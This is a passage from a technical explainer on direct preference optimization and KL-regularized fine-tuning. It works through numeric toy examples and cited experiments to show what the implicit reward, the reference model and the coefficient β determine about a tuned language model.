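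The implicit reward is therefore useful for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, but not for comparing answers to different prompts. Removing every response that scores below zero from a data set would be a mistake, because the cutoff would be stricter for some prompts than for others. A higher average score on one set of prompts than on another doesn't show that the model answers the first set better.

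Comparisons also leave the same per-prompt constant undetermined when a developer trains a separate reward model. But that model can score every answer to one prompt high and every answer to another low, and its scores may carry some information about prompts learned by generalizing. The implicit reward can't score all answers to a prompt high or all of them low, because raising the probability of some responses lowers the probability of others.

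Researchers met the same limit long before DPO in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward from an agent's behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economic models of people making a series of choices. Behavior determines the reward only up to a *potential*, a number attached to each situation the agent can be in. Changing the potentials and adjusting the rewards to compensate doesn't change what the agent does. If the prompt is the situation and the whole response is a single action, the potential is a constant for each prompt.

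### The scale

The target distribution depends on the reward only through r/β. The tuned model in the example is optimal for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1, for 0, 2 and 4 with β = 2, and for 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with β = 0.1. Without knowing β, we can rank the answers and tell that C leads B by as much as B leads A, but not whether either lead is large.

Even so, the log ratios show more about the reward than the behavior of a model trained on reward alone would. That model would always give C, which is consistent with any rewards that rank C highest. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) contains general versions of both results. A policy that maximizes reward determines the reward only up to changes that leave the best actions the best. If a policy instead samples actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, it determines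 the reward much more tightly, provided the observer knows the scale.

Human comparisons can supply the scale β. If people choose C over A 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts C's reward about two points above A's. The log ratios of C and A also differ by 2, so β must be 1. If people chose C 98% of the time, the gap would be about four points, and the same log ratios would imply β = 2. In DPO, the developer sets β beforehand and training adjusts the log ratios to match the choices. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a two-point reward gap corresponds to a 20-nat difference in log ratios.

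The unit of a reward inferred from comparisons depends on how consistent people are. Khorasani and colleagues write out the underlying assumption that each judge perceives a response's reward plus a random error and picks the response that seems better. For errors with a certain distribution, the probability of choosing y₁ is σ((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/q), where q is the size of the errors. Ordinary DPO assumes q = 1 for every prompt. But the choices determine only the reward gap divided by q, so if people choose y₁ 88% of the time, the gap could be two points with q = 1 or four points with q = 2. If people judge poems more erratically than arithmetic, the same difference in quality will look smaller for poems.

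Khorasani and colleagues ask whether information about the strength of a preference could determine q. They convert each strength rating into a *margin*, the amount by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's, and score each comparison as the reward gap minus the margin, divided by q. A single comparison can't determine q, even if we know its score and margin exactly. Several comparisons can, unless the margins can be written as differences between fixed numbers assigned to the responses.

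Suppose the margin is 1 for C over B, for B over A, and for C over A. No fixed values for A, B and C have these margins as their differences, because C would have to be both one point and two points above A. If we add the scores of the first two comparisons and subtract the score of the third, the unknown rewards cancel and leave −1/q, so we can solve for q.

This calculation is rarely possible with real data. Most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data had only one pair of responses, so they instead trained a small network to predict a relative scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt. They don't assume that this scale equals the size of people's errors.

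A developer can also rescale the reward and lose its original unit. After Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards, a point of reward no longer corresponded to fixed odds of being chosen.

### The reference model

The same tuned model is also optimal for other rewards if we measure from other reference models. Choose any distribution μ that gives every response some probability, and any β′ above zero. If the reward is β′ log(π/μ), the weights are

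μ(y|x) exp(log[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)]) = π(y|x).

The resulting weights already add up to one, so the optimum is π itself. Yamashita and colleagues prove this for the actual reference model and add that the reward can include any constant that depends only on the prompt. Lai and colleagues make the same point about any policy that gives probability only to responses that the reference model can produce. Neither argument requires the reference model to be the one that the developer used.

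If the reference model in the example is uniform, it gives each of the three answers a probability of one third. With β′ = 1, the implicit reward is log π + log 3, and we can drop the constant log 3.

| Response | Log ratio, true reference | log π, uniform reference |
|---|---|---|
| A, one line | −0.559 | −0.916 |
| B, explanation | 0.441 | −0.945 |
| C, explanation with example | 1.441 | −1.555 |

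Replacing the true reference model with a uniform one reverses the order, so the reward that the tuned model optimizes puts A first instead of C. The reward in the last column includes the true reference model's strong tendency to give one-line answers, which outweighs the two points that C gained from the original reward.

The same tuned model π is optimal for any reward r′ if the reference model is proportional to π exp(−r′/β′). If we reverse the original rewards, giving 2 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C, and set β′ = 1, the reference probabilities are 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. Reweighting these by exp(r′) and normalizing gives the tuned model's probabilities of 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211 again.

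*Reward Auditor* (2025), a paper on testing whether reward models are reliable, sets π_ref = 1 for every response when a DPO model's reference model is unavailable. The implicit reward is then β times the tuned model's log-probability, which ranks responses exactly as a uniform reference model would. In the example, this substitution would put the worst answer first.

The claim "this model optimizes r" is therefore true or false only relative to a stated reference model and β. Even with both stated, the claim may be trivial, because every model is exactly optimal for its own log ratio, including the model that wrote "when" over and over. Yamashita and colleagues caution that the implicit reward changes along with the model throughout their training, so the identity does not mean that training maximizes a fixed reward from the tests. To learn something from an implicit reward, we have to compare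 it with evidence from outside the two models, such as people's choices between new responses.

The developer knows which model the penalty used, which is a good reason to choose it as the reference, but that reason comes from the training record rather than the probabilities alone. Even the record may not determine the choice. For the dialogue data, Rafailov and colleagues could have measured from the original Pythia or from the version that they trained on preferred responses. Only the first choice would count the effect of that extra training as part of the reward.

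The competing descriptions give the same tuned model now, but different results if the training changes. Suppose the developer halves β and keeps the reward and the reference model the same. With the original reward and the true reference model, C rises from 21% to 52%. With log π as the reward and a uniform reference model, C falls to 13%.

A second model can therefore help decide between them. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that a single agent's behavior does not fully determine its reward, even if it is known how strongly randomness enters its choices. But comparing agents in different environments, or agents that discount future rewards at different rates, can determine the reward up to a constant.

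We can also recover the reward from two models tuned with different values of β. If they share a reward and a reference model, subtracting one model's log-probabilities from the other's cancels the reference term and leaves r(1/β₁ − 1/β₂) plus a constant. With β at 0.5 and 1, the differences in the example are −1.10, −0.10 and 0.90, which are the original rewards minus a constant. We don't need the reference model, but both runs have to reach their optimum.

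### Responses with zero probability

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the target distribution does too, however high the reward. Suppose a fourth answer D, a poem about the sky, has a reward of 1,000 and a reference probability of zero. Its weight is zero multiplied by a finite number, so the tuned model never writes it. The log ratio for D is undefined because it is the logarithm of zero divided by zero, and any reward for D fits the two models equally well. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a more general version of this result, in which changing the reward on events that never happen under the optimal policy does not change that policy's behavior.

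If the tuned model writes the poem, the poem's log ratio is infinite, and no finite reward makes the tuned model optimal relative to that reference model. A response that only the reference model can give has a log ratio of minus infinity. Finite rewards can make such a response very rare but never impossible, so a model that never uses a certain word is only a limiting case of the formula.

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but Zhao points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. The log ratio exists for such a response, but neither model may ever have produced it in training. Sampling only from the most likely tokens can create true zeros, and the output distribution is then no longer the π in the formula.

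## What the reference model adds to the objective

In the example of the blue sky, the tuned model is optimal for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 if we measure from the true reference model. If we measure from a uniform one, it is optimal for a reward that puts the one-line answer first. These two rewards differ by a bonus for whatever the true reference model already tended to write, and rearranging the objective makes the bonus visible. The KL penalty splits into a reference term and an entropy term, so the objective becomes

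J(π) = E[r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x)] + β H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the same decomposition as a lemma. Fine-tuning therefore maximizes an *effective reward*, r + β log π_ref, plus a bonus for variety that favors no particular response.

| Response | Reward | β log π_ref | Effective reward | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
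| A, one line | 0 | −0.357 | −0.357 | 0.400 |
| B, explanation | 1 | −1.386 | −0.386 | 0.389 |
| C, explanation with example | 2 | −2.996 | −0.996 | 0.211 |

The raters score C two points above A, but the reference term lowers C's score by 2.64 points relative to A's, so the effective rewards rank the answers in the opposite order. The best model would always give A if there were no entropy term, but with the term it gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(effective reward/β), shown in the last column.

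### The price of an improbable response

Two responses are equally likely under the target distribution when their effective rewards are equal. If the reference model is k times less likely to write one response than the other, that response needs β ln k more reward to be equally likely under the target. A response 1,000 times less likely needs 6.9β more reward, and each further factor of ten adds 2.3β.

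At β = 1, the unlikely response needs a reward 6.9 points higher to offset its lower probability under the reference model. In the Bradley–Terry model, people would have to prefer it 999 times out of 1,000. At β = 0.1, it needs a reward only 0.69 points higher, which corresponds to a preference of two people in three.

If each token has a probability of about 0.5, ten extra tokens make a response about 1,000 times less likely under the reference model. The tuned model can still give long answers, because there are many more of them than short ones and their probabilities add up. If all the responses in a group have the same reward, the group's total probability follows the same rule as the probability of a single response. A, B and C are groups like this, since a model can word even a one-line answer in many ways. One exact wording of a long explanation may need a very high reward to become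 likely, but the reward needed to make the model explain at all depends on how often the reference model explains things.

### Reference odds times human odds

Dividing the formula for the target distribution at one response by the same formula at another cancels the partition function:

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β).

The tuned odds between two responses are their reference odds times a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. Equally good responses therefore keep the odds they had before fine-tuning. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) contrasts this with a method in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. That method's optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by the exponential of a different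 quantity, which measures how much more likely a response becomes once the model sees a correct solution. Common solutions usually gain most, because the solutions shown to the copy tend to resemble them. In a test with 100 possible actions and two separate, equally rewarded regions, reinforcement learning with any positive β kept both regions, while the imitation method ended up in whichever region the starting model slightly favored.

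But keeping the reference odds does not guarantee variety. If the reference model writes one correct proof 99 times as often as another, so does the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the target itself tends to be concentrated on a few answers.

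A drawback of the odds rule is that the tuned model can still favor an answer when most raters prefer another. Suppose β = 1 and a question has two possible answers, the first of which the reference model gives 90% of the time. If 60% of raters also prefer the first answer, the tuned odds are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, so the tuned model gives it 93% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer the second answer instead, the odds are 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 to 1, and the tuned model still gives the first answer 86% of the time.

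*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch an algorithmic bias because it remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Only a uniform reference model with β = 1 would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split. Stopping training early reduces the mismatch but doesn't change the training target, and replacing the KL divergence with related divergences doesn't remove the reference odds from that target. In the extreme case, which the paper calls *preference collapse*, the reference model almost never gives an answer, so the tuned model almost never gives it, and the preference of the minority who favor it is lost.

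To see whether such extreme odds occur, Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and computed how the reference model's probability divided between them. One response usually had nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's predicted preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length explain the uneven split, since a response's probability shrinks with every token.

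That explanation weakens the link to minority opinion. Two responses that both recommend coffee can have odds of a million to one because one is a sentence longer. To learn whether the model neglects tea drinkers, we would have to add up the probabilities of all responses that recommend tea, which this measurement doesn't do. The odds rule still applies to those totals, but they are probably less lopsided than the odds between two particular texts.

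### Training without the reference term

Xiao and colleagues then asked which penalty would make the tuned model's probabilities match the raters' preferences, so that each response gets probability exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses. They derived and solved a differential equation for the penalty, which gave an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. This is equivalent to deleting β log π_ref from the effective objective and setting β to 1.

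Training with the entropy bonus alone produced gibberish. For OPT-1.3B, *perplexity*, which is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens it writes, was about 2,344 after this training and about 7 after training with the usual KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48.

OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. A model that picks among them uniformly at random has an entropy of 108 nats. With an entropy weight of 1, it would score higher than a model that always gives the same excellent answer, unless its average reward were at least 108 points lower. Reward models are trained on comparisons of readable text, which does not ensure such low scores for nonsense. The reference model supplies the missing penalty because it gives random strings extremely low probabilities.

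Xiao and colleagues' practical version therefore applies the KL penalty only where the reference probability is below a threshold, and uses the plain entropy bonus elsewhere. They measured how far the tuned model's odds between pairs of responses diverged from the reward model's predictions. This divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so a large mismatch remained, particularly for Llama.

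The improvement also had side effects. In the Llama run that reached 1.57, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method was supposed to encourage variety. The paper suggests that the threshold made the model focus on responses above it. Length strongly affects the odds between two responses, so the match may also have improved partly because the tuned model now writes almost everything at the same length.

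### Separate weights for variety and familiarity

In the usual objective, β multiplies both the entropy and the reference term, so a developer can't change one without the other. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the entropy its own weight, α, and keep β for the reference term. The optimum becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x,y)/α).

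They point out that with β = 0.1 the usual objective raises people's preferences to the tenth power. If 80% of people prefer one answer and the reference model is neutral, the target gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Applied to the 60/40 example, in which the reference model gives its favorite 90% of the time, the formula yields these shares for the favorite:

| Objective | If 60% of people prefer the favorite | If 40% of people prefer it |
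|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 93% | 86% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 13.5% |
| Entropy weight 1, reference weight 0.1 | 65% | 45% |
| Entropy weight 1, no reference term | 60% | 40% |

The fine-tuned model mostly follows the reference model at β = 1 and the majority's preference at β = 0.1. Neither setting reproduces the split in preferences, but a full entropy weight with a small reference weight comes close.

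Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure. The algebra favors the second account, since removing the penalty leaves a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer. Slocum and colleagues do show that one coefficient can't give the entropy enough weight without also keeping the model close to the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the KL-regularized optimum gives every possible action some probability, but this does little to preserve diversity if an answer's probability is as low as one in a million.

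Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using DPO and a modified DPO loss with the two weights. When they asked the DPO model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, it repeatedly wrote about a Dr. Amelia with an ailing father. Their method produced more varied names, relationships and plots. The usual way to get variety is to raise the *temperature*, which flattens the probabilities of each next token, but unlikely tokens then accumulate and the text soon becomes incoherent. Changing α instead flattens the distribution over whole responses. Slocum and colleagues compared the methods on nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Their method gave a better trade-off than temperature on all nine and beat every other sampling method they tried on six.

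Variety also helped with hard problems when the model could try many times. On the hardest questions from a set of grade-school math problems, the new method beat standard DPO by 10% with 128 attempts per question, and it needed 84 attempts to match standard DPO's result with 128. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The new method also improved how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. With standard DPO, that match was worse than before preference training.

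They found that full proportional representation (α = 1) was too much, and that values between 0.1 and 1 worked best. One explanation they offer is that some disagreement is just error. In the data set they used for the stories, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that is probably noise. If four raters out of five choose the correct answer and one misreads the question, a model that gives the wrong answer 20% of the time doesn't reflect anyone's view. Xiao and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they want preferences to match only on questions of opinion.

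### Rankings by the implicit reward and by the model itself

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how strongly the reference model constrains a model trained with DPO. They started from two open models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. Each served as the reference model for its own fine-tuning. The training data contained 64,000 pairs of responses, in which GPT-4 had scored the preferred response higher.

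For held-out pairs, they checked whether the preferred response had the higher implicit reward and whether it had the higher probability under the tuned model. They also scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 804 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one written by GPT-4. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

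| β | Mistral: implicit reward correct | Mistral: own probability correct | Mistral: AlpacaEval | Tulu: implicit reward correct | Tulu: own probability correct | Tulu: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 7.57 | 50.0% | 43.9% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 | 77.3% | 46.2% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 | 77.8% | 48.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 | 76.6% | 53.6% | 10.46 |
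| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 | 75.8% | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 | 75.0% | 68.0% | degenerate text |

At β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward identified the preferred response 71.8% of the time, while the model's own probabilities did no better than chance. The odds rule explains the gap, because a response's log-probability is its implicit reward divided by β, plus its log-probability under the reference model. A one-point lead in implicit reward can therefore overcome a reference log-probability deficit of up to 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 200 nats at β = 0.005. The reference models ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so the preferred response often started with a deficit. As β fell, the models' own rankings improved greatly, but the implicit reward's accuracy changed little.

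Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most leading preference-tuned models gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. They conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

Better ranking did not always produce better writing, though. The Mistral model ranked pairs best at β = 0.005, but its AlpacaEval score was higher at every larger β in the table. The Tulu model's score peaked at β = 0.02 and fell below its original score at 0.01, and its output collapsed at 0.005. A smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model also did best at 0.02 and collapsed at 0.001. Liu, Liu and Cohan traced part of the problem to enormous changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, above all the token that ends a response. A penalty on the whole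 response doesn't prevent such changes. At smaller β, DPO suppressed the end-of-response token more, and answers generally became longer.

The benchmark scores come from one automated judge, and the smaller differences, such as 16.06 against 16.25, may be noise. But as the penalty was relaxed, both 7-billion-parameter models improved for a while and then quickly got worse. Two earlier projects that trained similar models used β = 0.1, which was not the best setting for either.

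### The reference model as a margin

A blog post by Kyunghyun Cho, *Continued musing on DPO*, offers another way to understand the ranking gap. Cho gives the reference term in the DPO loss its own weight, γ, so the quantity inside the logistic function becomes

β log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − γ log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

Ordinary DPO sets γ = β. Slocum and colleagues' modified loss has the same form, with α and β in place of Cho's β and γ. Cho interprets the reference term as a margin that the tuned model must reach. If the reference model gives the wrong response a higher probability than the right one, the margin is negative, so the tuned model can reach it while still giving the wrong response a higher probability. The margin is positive when the reference model already gives the right response a higher probability, and the tuned model's ratio of right to wrong probability must then be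 at least as large as the reference model's.

Cho analyzes this with a simplified loss that is zero once the tuned model reaches the margin. With a very large γ, training ignores the pairs that the reference model gets wrong and keeps widening the gap on those it already gets right. With γ = 0, training corrects any pair that the tuned model gets wrong, but nothing holds the model near its starting point. In ordinary DPO, every pair's gradient starts with a factor of 0.5, so training has an effect from the first step. Cho suggests that ordinary DPO learns very little at first, because the tuned model starts as a copy of the reference model and meets every margin exactly, but this is true of the simplified loss instead.

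A separate γ lets a developer adjust for the reference model's confidence without also changing β, which ordinary DPO doesn't allow. Cho points out that two reference models may rank all responses identically while one is far more confident than the other. Ordinary DPO would treat them as very different starting points.

### Doing without a reference model

Setting γ = 0 leaves the reward as β log π(y|x). Using this quantity in place of the log ratio gave the wrong ranking of the blue-sky answers, but it is the correct implicit reward for a model trained with this loss. Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that the loss corresponds to maximizing reward plus β times entropy, with no reference term, much like the first method of Xiao and colleagues.

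With the best β for each method, the Mistral model trained without a reference model scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.25 for DPO. Its best β was 100, while DPO's was 0.01. Its answers were twice as long as DPO's and more than three times as long as the original model's. Yet its own probabilities ranked 69.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for DPO. It learned the preferences in the data better but wrote worse answers, so the reference model was contributing something that the comparisons lacked.

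Another variant used the probability that the original model would write the response without seeing the instruction as its reference. It scored 13.63. The general plausibility of a text is therefore not a full substitute for its plausibility as an answer to the instruction.

Published methods without a reference model usually add something to replace it. ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length and requires a constant margin between the two responses. ORPO had outperformed a DPO model trained with β = 0.1, but its AlpacaEval score of 14.7 was below the 16.25 that Liu, Liu and Cohan reported for DPO with β = 0.01 in a comparable setting. An advantage over DPO at a single β may therefore be due only to a poor choice of β.

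### Borrowing a stronger reference model

If the tuned model keeps the reference model's tendencies, starting from a reference model with better tendencies should help. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that the KL penalty preserves variety but somewhat lowers training accuracy. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the starting model is capable, but the penalty can hold back learning when the starting model is weak.

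Liu, Liu and Cohan tested two stronger models as references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40.

| Model in training | Original score | Own reference | Mistral v0.2 reference | Llama 3 reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

These are the best scores across the values of β that Liu, Liu and Cohan tried. The Mistral model gained most from the reference that shares its base, and Tulu 2, which comes from Llama 2, gained from Llama 3. With Mistral v0.2 as the reference, Tulu 2 ended up worse than before, and its output collapsed at β = 0.1 and below. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a stronger reference model helps only if it is compatible with the model in training, and they suggest that similar architecture or training data makes models compatible.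 The evidence is thin, with two models and two stronger references, but it rules out the idea that the strongest available reference is always best. Compatible models don't need to use the same tokenizer, since Tulu 2 gained from Llama 3 even though their tokenizers differ.

The best β in the two successful pairings was 1. When each model served as its own reference, the best values were much lower, at 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2. A large β keeps the target close to the reference model, so part of the gain probably came from learning to resemble a better model. The Mistral model scored 20.25, almost exactly the same as its reference model.

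*Pre-DPO* (2025) first tunes a model with ordinary preference training, then starts again from the original model and trains on the same data with the tuned model as the reference. If both rounds reached their optimum with the same reward and β, the second would add another factor of exp(r/β), making the final target π_ref exp(2r/β), the same as a single round with half the β. Any further benefit must come from the training process, and *Pre-DPO* argues that the new reference improves how training weights the examples. Liu, Liu and Cohan tried something similar with the Mistral model, using β = 0.01 in the first round and several values in the second. The score rose from 16.24 to 16.75 with β = 1 in the second round, although by the same arithmetic the two rounds together have nearly the same target as the first alone.

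Other methods update the reference model during training. The survey of DPO by Liu and colleagues cites a comparison, M-DPO, in which a changing reference did better than a fixed one.

### Several reference models at once

A developer can also penalize divergence from several reference models, with weights that add up to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum, which has the same form as with one reference model, except that a weighted geometric mean of all the models replaces π_ref. In the effective reward, β log π_ref becomes β times the weighted average of the models' log-probabilities.

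Suppose the penalty is split equally between the toy example's reference model (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and a second one with the probabilities of A and C swapped (0.05, 0.25, 0.70). Their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, is 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C. With β = 1, the target gives C 61% of the time, compared with 21% under the original reference model alone. An earlier method by Le and colleagues (2024) optimizes a lower bound on the objective, which leads to a harmonic mean. This mean gives less weight to responses that are unlikely under any one model, so the target would give C only 47% of the time. Under both formulas, a response that has zero probability under any one reference model also has zero probability in the target.

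The developer also chooses the weights. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) tests ways of setting them, using seven reference models to tune a model with half a billion parameters. One method records each reference model's successes and failures and, for every batch of data, picks one at random, favoring those with better records. The penalty then pulls the tuned model toward different reference models at different times. The log ratio against any one of the seven would count the pull of the other six as part of the reward.

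## What the coefficient β sets

With the reward and the reference model fixed, changing β changes the target distribution. When β is very large, the target nearly matches the reference model. As β approaches zero, the target puts nearly all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. In the blue-sky example, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 for every value of β.

| β | A, one line | B, explanation | C, explanation with example | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
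|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.561 | 0.330 | 0.109 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

A is the most likely answer when β is above 0.97, B when β is between 0.62 and 0.97, and C when β is below 0.62. These thresholds follow from the odds rule. The reference model generates C one-fifth as often as B, and C's reward is one point higher, so C becomes more likely than B when 1/β exceeds ln 5 ≈ 1.61, which means β is below 0.62.

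As β falls, B's share rises from 25% to a peak of 40% near β = 0.76 and then falls toward zero. A response gains probability only while its reward is above the model's current average, and that average eventually rises past B's reward of 1. B's implicit reward is 0.44 at β = 1 but −0.70 at β = 0.1, although it exceeds A's by one point in both cases. The sign of a log ratio depends on how strongly the developer optimized as well as on the reward.

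β is also an exchange rate. At the optimum, one more small step away from the reference model gains β points of reward per nat. Lowering β from 2 to 1 adds 0.26 points for 0.20 nats, or 1.3 points per nat. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 0.62 points for 1.89 nats, or 0.33 per nat.

### Reward gained near the reference model

How much reward should a developer expect for a given β? The target multiplies the reference probability of each response by w = exp(r/β)/Z, and w averages to one over the reference model's responses. The gain in average reward is therefore a covariance,

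E_π*[r] − E_ref[r] = E_ref[r·w] − E_ref[r]·E_ref[w] = Cov_ref(r, w).

The right side can be computed without a tuned model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* to predict the result of fine-tuning beforehand. They draw responses from the reference model, score them with the reward model, and compute the gain for any β. Fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, but small values of β required more because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the average.

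If β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and w is close to 1 + (r − m)/β, where m is the average reward under the reference model. Substituting this into the covariance gives

gain ≈ Var(r)/β,

with the variance taken over the reference model's responses. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the average squared relative change in probability, so

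KL ≈ Var(r)/(2β²).

Eliminating β leaves gain ≈ √(2 · Var(r) · KL). Near the reference model, four times the divergence gains only twice the reward.

The variance in the example is 0.3275.

| β | Exact gain | Var/β | Exact KL | Var/(2β²) | √(2 · Var · exact KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.164 | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.328 | 0.252 | 0.164 | 0.406 |
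| 0.5 | 1.035 | 0.655 | 1.106 | 0.655 | 0.851 |
| 0.1 | 1.650 | 3.275 | 2.993 | 16.375 | 1.400 |

The approximations are good at β = 10 and rough at β = 1. At β = 0.1 they predict a gain of 3.3 points, twice the largest possible. The average reward rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the reward's variance under the current target, but the approximations hold that variance fixed at its value under the reference model. As β falls, the variance first grows, as the model starts to mix all three answers, and then shrinks toward zero once the model almost always gives C.

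Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed the square-root relation in practice. They fine-tuned models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence during training. The curves were nearly straight, and curves for different sizes were roughly parallel when the same reward model scored all the models. Korbak and colleagues listed the square-root relation among the regularities their Bayesian account did not yet explain.

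The approximation above, which follows from the same formula for the target, explains only part of the pattern, because it compares optima at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues plotted successive stages of single training runs. Their own explanation, which covers single runs, is that a small change in a model's probabilities changes the average reward in proportion, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to its square. Any smooth path away from a model not yet optimized for reward therefore starts as a straight line on their plot. Of these paths, the one through the target distributions has the steepest slope.

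Bai and colleagues inferred from the straight lines that most of their training stayed in the region of small changes. But if the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed, the target's rewards have the same distribution shifted up by Var(r)/β, and the square-root formula is exact at every β. The line would then also be straight, however far the model moved.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gain that doesn't need either condition. The gain is β times the sum of the KL divergences from the reference model to the target and from the target to the reference model. In the example at β = 1, these are 0.25 and 0.21 nats, which add up to the gain of 0.46. Close to the reference model, both divergences are about Var(r)/(2β²), and the formula reduces to the square-root relation. Their claim that the formula disproves this relation is therefore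 too strong.

Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the reward for a given divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved such a bound for rewards with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, but its constant can be larger than 2 · Var(r). In the example, the exact gain is above √(2 · Var · KL) at every β in the table because high rewards are rare under the reference model. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, though, two common reinforcement learning methods gained much less reward than the exact formula allows for the same divergence.

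### Why advice about β in DPO conflicts

Published advice on DPO conflicts even on the direction of β's effect. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, writes that a large β moves the model aggressively and a small one keeps it close to the reference model, but a table in the same chapter calls β = 0.01 "very aggressive" and 0.5 "very conservative". Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a documentation page for a training service, agrees with the table and recommends starting at 0.1. *SP^2DPO* (2026) agrees with Roitman's text, stating that larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones tie the model more tightly to the reference.

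Both descriptions are correct, for different data. Let Δ be the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, so that the DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ). Suppose many people judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer the first response. The average loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = p, which means

Δ = logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

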